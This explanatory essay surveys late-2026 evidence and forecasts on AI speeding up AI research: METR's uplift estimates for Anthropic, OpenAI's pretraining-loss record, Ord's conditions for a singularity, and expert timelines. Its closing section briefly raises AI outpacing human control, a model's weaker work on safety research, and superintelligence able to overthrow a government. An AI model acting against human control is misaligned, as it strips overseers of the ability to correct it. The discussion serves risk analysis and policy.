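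Others had estimated much less just months before. In a spring post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the uplift at about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering work alone. By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 1.55 would speed up progress by about 27%. Kwa (2026) inferred an uplift of more than 2 in July from the growth in Anthropic's code. These estimates differ in their dates and models, and AI could have improved a great deal between spring and October. Still, a rise from 1.55 to 10 in about half a year would be extraordinary, which is a reason to look again at what else might have grown.

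### The case for experimental compute

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, and that leaves room for experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because they now have more ideas worth testing. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which

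$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

If AI triples labor productivity and the company responds by tripling its research compute, software progress also triples. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from labor and 45% from compute. Multiplying METR's 80% by the 55% labor share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half.

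The same correction makes Cotra's result less extreme. This model requires an uplift of 5.3 for software progress to go 2.5 times as fast with no extra chips. If research compute rises in proportion to the uplift, an uplift of 2.5 is enough, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. This lower figure is much closer to what Kwa inferred from code.

However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, rather than observing it. If a company can get more research chips only at steeply rising prices, or by diverting chips that serve paying customers, it will add fewer than Tadepalli's model predicts, and AI's share will be larger. A breakdown of Anthropic's chips by use would show directly how much compute it added for research.

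How much AI has caused also depends on what "cause" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers so productive, the whole 80% would disappear without AI, and METR's figure is right for a comparison with a world without AI. If the comparison is instead with a world that had AI but not the extra chips, Tadepalli's lower share is closer. The second comparison is the relevant one for whether the loop can sustain itself, unless better models also earn the money that pays for the chips.

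### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the log-perplexity of its base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining only. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. They do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

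$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here *p* is the probability of the token that actually came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. A lower value means better prediction. OpenAI used test text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, the typical chance that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. (These are geometric averages.) Pachocki wants developers to adopt the measure as a common basis for safety standards, and judged this urgent enough to outweigh the cost of letting competitors see where OpenAI stands.

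OpenAI gave figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its training compute, suggest that progress should slow, because each further reduction in loss normally takes more compute than the last.

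thezvi points out that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI got most of its progress in those years from post-training, including the training that taught models to reason at length before answering, and log-perplexity doesn't capture those gains. The old rate of improvement in log-perplexity was therefore low, and a sevenfold increase in it doesn't mean that OpenAI's AI is improving seven times as fast.

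The early line isn't a steady trend either. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, more than three and a half years of progress at the fitted rate. GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year or so later. This suggests OpenAI could have reached a lower loss earlier if it had kept training larger models. Some of the recent fall may therefore come from a decision to put more effort and compute back into pretraining. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall comes from bigger runs and how much from better methods.

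Measurement could also account for part of the change. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new one makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, its early progress would look slower than it was. Toby Ord has suggested that the whole shape of the curve may be an artifact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small.

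A change this large is probably not entirely an artifact, and several models in a row have continued it, so the record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has sped up. It is weak evidence about the cause, because a loss curve would look the same whether people or AI agents had found the improvements.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

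Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements can be true. AI research gets harder as it advances, so AI may have to contribute more and more just to keep progress steady. Suppose that Google's pace would have dropped by 20% without AI, and that AI makes research 25% faster. The pace is then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the same as before. The company's index would show no acceleration, even though AI was responsible for a fifth of the progress. A lab can also release models more often, with a smaller improvement each time, without changing the slope of its index. The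 situation may also have changed between the period covered by the October report and the interview.

Google's steady index is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's 1.9, but the two companies use different indexes and starting points. A company that was behind can speed up for a while by adopting methods its rivals already use. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would also put Anthropic closer to Google. Anthropic may also get more out of AI. Claude was writing nearly all of the company's code by September, while people at Google were still involved in nearly nine out of ten code changes.

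OpenAI's sevenfold figure is compatible with both, because it covers one stage of development, pretraining, and starts from a period when pretraining had almost stopped improving. If pretraining accounted for a tenth of a company's progress and then improved seven times as fast while everything else stayed the same, overall progress would be 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 times as fast. The tenth is an illustration, as OpenAI has not published the real share.

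## What the feedback does to the speed and predictability of progress

Even if AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, the pace could keep rising, settle at a new level or fall back. If it keeps rising, the growth equation implies a singularity, where algorithmic efficiency, *A*, goes to infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this result comes from the form of the equation. With real feedback, progress could grow faster than any exponential without a singularity.

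### Faster than exponential

A quantity outruns every exponential if its percentage growth rate eventually passes any fixed level. In the growth equation this happens when the exponent *p* is above 1, and it always ends in a finite-time singularity. Ord's August 2026 paper gives a counterexample:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \ln A$$

The growth rate here is ln *A*, which rises without limit as *A* grows, but much more slowly than *A*. The value of *A* is squared at regular intervals, so if it starts at 2 it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It eventually outgrows any exponential, but it is finite at every date.

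AI research could follow this equation if the number of AI researchers grew in step with *A* and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. But if they got in each other's way even a little, or if ideas became harder to find, progress would no longer follow it. If improvement were continuous, this kind of growth would have little practical importance.

Improvement comes in steps because each trip around the feedback loop takes time. When a microphone stands 30 meters from its loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, which listeners often don't notice. In AI development, the steps can last months.

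Ord's theorem covers growth in steps. Let $T_n$ be the generation time of the *n*th trip around the loop and $\Delta A_n$ the amount that the trip adds to *A*. There is a singularity if and only if

$$\sum T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty$$

A singularity requires both that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time and that their gains add up to an infinite total. If the trips take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and no gain per trip is large enough to produce a singularity. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all fit into two years, and a singularity occurs even if each trip adds only the same fixed amount to *A*.

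A shrinking doubling time is therefore not a sign of a coming singularity. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and successive models multiply *A* by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. But the company still finishes only two models a year, so *A* can't become infinite at any date.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example does meet both conditions. In it, AI takes over the work of keeping Moore's Law going, so each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes 2 years, the second 1 year and the third half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years. In Yudkowsky's example of the Intel engineers, they fit into 3 years.

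Now suppose that each doubling needs a new model, and that training one takes at least three months.

| Months elapsed | *A* with no minimum | *A* with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | Infinite | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |

With the minimum, *A* ends up doubling every three months, which is eight times as fast as at the start but still exponential. The two columns are identical for the first 45 months, so even someone who measured *A* perfectly throughout that period couldn't tell from the measurements which column they were in.

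Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum loop length. The loops that could improve AI take anywhere from decades, for inventing a successor to today's chip-making machines, to seconds, for an agent that rewrites its own instructions. The shortest loops probably stop producing gains quickly if the model stays the same. Eth and Davidson describe ever-shorter training runs that would satisfy the theorem in principle, but they don't claim that runs could keep shrinking forever.

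Ord therefore considers it plausible that progress would go through several phases. It would start out exponential at the pace of human research, accelerate while automation shortens the loop, and become exponential again at a much higher rate once the loop can't get any shorter. It would then level off, possibly well below the best that physics allows, for instance because the training data lack information a model would need.

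Progress in the fast phases is still fast. Even if AI only made everything go ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

### Growth spurts and narrow gains

The acceleration could also be uneven, because AI helps with some parts of AI development more than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models this by splitting algorithmic efficiency into two parts. If a training run needs two processes and their computing costs add up, then

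$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose the two processes start out requiring equal effort, and AI can improve only the second. Each time AI halves the effort that process requires, the total falls, from 100 units to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.3. Overall efficiency rises by 33%, then 20%, then 11%. It can never exceed twice its starting level, however much AI improves the second process.

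Some processes also have little room to improve. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, the best possible kernel is only twice as good. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and might do so again.

The economists call the result a growth spurt. During a spurt, the feedback loop can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, then stop meeting it once the easy part is finished. Another spurt could follow if AI learned to improve the part that was limiting progress. This is a reason to be careful when interpreting a single year of fast progress, including Anthropic's, because a spurt and the start of a longer acceleration would look much the same.

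Progress can also be uneven across skills. The feedback loop needs only the skills useful for AI research, which the nine economists call narrow capabilities, while most of the economy depends on broader ones. AI could get better at research faster and faster while its usefulness to a hospital or a law firm improved at the old rate.

Broad capabilities can accelerate too only if each gain in *A* keeps improving them about as much as before. If a doubling of *A* used to add four points on a test of broad skill and now adds two, *A* has to double twice as often just to keep that skill improving at its old pace. Each gain could add less if broad skills depend on data that AI companies don't have. Models are also harder to train on work that no program can check, so an acceleration would probably favor software, mathematics and similar fields.

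In a survey the economists cite, nine in ten of over 5,000 executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The small effect so far is partly due to the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so it doesn't show that the models lack broad skills. Narrow research could also produce broad gains all at once, for example if an AI that was only trying to raise a benchmark score discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

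### Why the dates are hard to predict

A forecaster who knew exactly when AI would take over all AI research would still need to know the returns to research, *r*. The table uses the growth equation with a fixed stock of chips and no crowding, and assumes the first doubling of *A* after full automation takes three months.

| Returns to research, *r* | Time for a 1,000-fold gain | Time for a million-fold gain |
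|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.1 years | 41 years |
| 0.9 | 3.6 years | 11 years |
| 1.0 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.1 | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.2 | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |

The million-fold gain takes about two years in the last row and four decades in the first. Existing estimates of *r* for language models are too uncertain to rule out any row of the table. At an *r* of 1.2, the last doubling would take about ten days. Companies would need either extremely short training runs or very large gains from each run to achieve that, so the times at the bottom of the table are probably too short.

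Ord argues that whether growth explodes depends on the whole course of the process, and weak returns in one stretch can give way to strong returns later. This year's *r* therefore can't settle whether growth will explode, though a value above 1 is some evidence that it will.

Forecasters could once avoid these problems by extrapolating past trends, even if they didn't understand what caused the trends. AI progress was steady because its inputs, mainly researchers and chips, grew steadily. AI labor is now one of those inputs, and it grows with AI progress, which is what forecasters are trying to predict.

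A change in the rate of AI progress adds up quickly. METR's time horizon measures the length of task that AI can complete. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculates that this horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but was doubling about every 135 days in 2025. Over two years, the slower rate would multiply it by 11 and the faster rate by 42. Forecasters also have to decide whether a faster year is a new trend or noise.

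The time horizon also has problems at the top end. It depends on how reliably a model succeeds, so it could in principle go to infinity if the model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even though the model's abilities would still be finite. METR's test also has no tasks that take humans longer than 16 hours.

Progress can also fall below the trend. The nine economists note that companies may run short of power or capital, or that the economy may grow too slowly to keep paying for more chips. Politics can bring surprises too, as when local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

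The people with the best evidence often can't share it, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show. An outsider who sees only public models may be looking at progress that is months old.

This gap could widen if the best research models stay inside the companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. (The paper's abstract has a higher count, saying that 17 of the 25 expected the most advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.)

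The researchers' main reason for keeping a model internal was competition, since selling a model that is good at AI research helps rivals catch up. Another was the value of chips for research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by renting those chips to customers. But companies also have to keep showing investors revenue, which is hard with a model they don't sell.

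### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have recently both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Greenblatt found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling until results began to disappoint. Such progress might have meant models completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. Instead, Greenblatt judged progress to be perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

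Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI taking over AI research, were also too low. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group published them less than three months before METR's assessment, using a mathematical model. Even in the model's most aggressive version, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November was below 4%. The group now interprets METR's figures as implying a speed-up of that size, which puts Anthropic about five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

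The size of this miss depends on whether METR's estimate is right. At METR's low-end estimate, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. The miss would also shrink if Tadepalli is right that much of the acceleration came from extra chips. But the forecasters mostly accepted METR's central estimate and changed their minds. Mowshowitz was less impressed by the news, pointing out that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

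In a pilot study that METR ran in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%. The nine economists list these figures among the best evidence for an acceleration, although both groups thought a tripling unlikely. The top of METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, already reaches that threshold, and the forecast period has more than two years left.

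The 25 interviews from the same summer record what people closer to the work expected. Most interviewees described a similar sequence, from coding assistants to agents that do parts of a research project and then to systems that run whole projects. Beyond that point their predictions diverged. Field and colleagues found that researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

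The two sides explained their disagreement differently. People at the companies said they had watched one skeptical argument after another fail. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and others noted that companies need to impress investors and tend to attract people who already believe in the technology. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and the sample wasn't random, so the split is a better guide to the arguments than to how common each view is.

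One participant proposed AI that gives AI researchers a tenfold uplift as a milestone. About a year later, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about twelvefold in an informal poll. This could be a striking success for the companies' side, or it could show how hard it is to tell when a milestone has passed.

### What forecasters expect now

Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It starts from the estimate that AI already speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Better models should speed them up further, which should produce better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds, a few more rounds would be enough to reach superintelligence.

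The weak point of the extrapolation is its assumption that the loop is already strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Part of the tenfold uplift only offsets that difficulty, and so would part of any further uplift. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. Still, she has a good record. According to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, she came third of more than 400 participants in a survey of AI forecasts for 2025.

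Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
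|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Claude does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

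The dates are fairly close together, but this is weaker support than it looks because most of the methods rely on the same year of data from one company, and several extend a curve that has only just bent upward. A temporary growth spurt would skew the estimates from all of them. The earliest date comes from the model that had just failed, using only the runs that fit. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date.

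In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The other forecasts tend to combine these two conclusions.

To Davidson, better models seem to add much more research labor than he had believed, but it is less clear that this labor can keep raising research effort without more chips. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although its training compute wasn't growing any faster. This counts against the view that extra labor is nearly useless without a matching increase in computing power, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson, who spent years developing the case for an intelligence explosion, concludes that it "could still go either way".

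Patel's change of mind was larger. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13 he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. METR's report was part of the reason. He had also seen AI advance quickly in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, and concluded that much of AI research is similar.

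In his reply to critics, Patel still says that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work. He considers it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar jobs. His forecast therefore depends on narrow gains leading to broad ones, as AI gets good at AI research and that research then supplies the missing abilities.

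The longest forecast comes from Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil co-wrote the study that found it hard to measure how ideas respond to extra researchers. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%.

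Erdil gives a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years and even odds that full automation takes more than 13. One would expect a spread this wide from someone who thinks the loop may be near its threshold but doesn't know on which side. The wide spread also makes Erdil hard to prove wrong soon, although he made some predictions that others can check. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

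Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% isn't very important in practice. Either number is high enough that society needs a plan.

### Less time for testing and safeguards

Suppose a company's safety team needs three months to test a new model thoroughly, however fast the company's research is moving. If research doubles in speed, the company makes as much progress during testing as it used to make in six months. At Ord's tenfold pace, it makes two and a half years' worth, so the team's findings describe a model that is already obsolete.

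AI can speed up testing too, but probably not all of it. A 12-week review might consist of eight weeks of analysis and four weeks of watching how people use the model. If AI does the analysis ten times as fast, the review takes 4.8 weeks. If capabilities research also goes ten times as fast, the company makes as much progress during that review as it used to make in 48 weeks, four times as much as during the old review. Safeguards would then fall behind even though testing is much faster. They would fall further behind if models did worse work on safety research than on capabilities research, as GPT-6 Astra did.

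Larger jumps between releases mean fewer warnings, because society learns about AI partly from the failures of models too weak to do serious harm. Ord also points out that faster progress turns a small lead into a large one. If progress becomes ten times faster, a rival three months behind has a capability gap that would have taken two and a half years to close at the old pace. This could tempt the leader to press on and the rival to cut corners.

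In 17 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, researchers raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The researchers disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", capabilities that would trigger a strong response. A precise line, such as a benchmark score, can fail to capture the danger it is meant to indicate, while a vague one is hard to enforce. If a government sets the line too early, it may block useful work, but when progress is fast, even a short delay may make it too late.

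Many of the skeptics preferred requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Ord also lists as options a limit on how much capability can rise in a month and compulsory pauses at set levels.

Some forecasters want AI companies to slow down now. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, because they don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants companies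 to stop making algorithmic progress at the frontier until their security and their methods for controlling AI are ready for it. That would slow the part of AI development that the feedback loop speeds up most directly, but researchers could still use existing models to work on safeguards.
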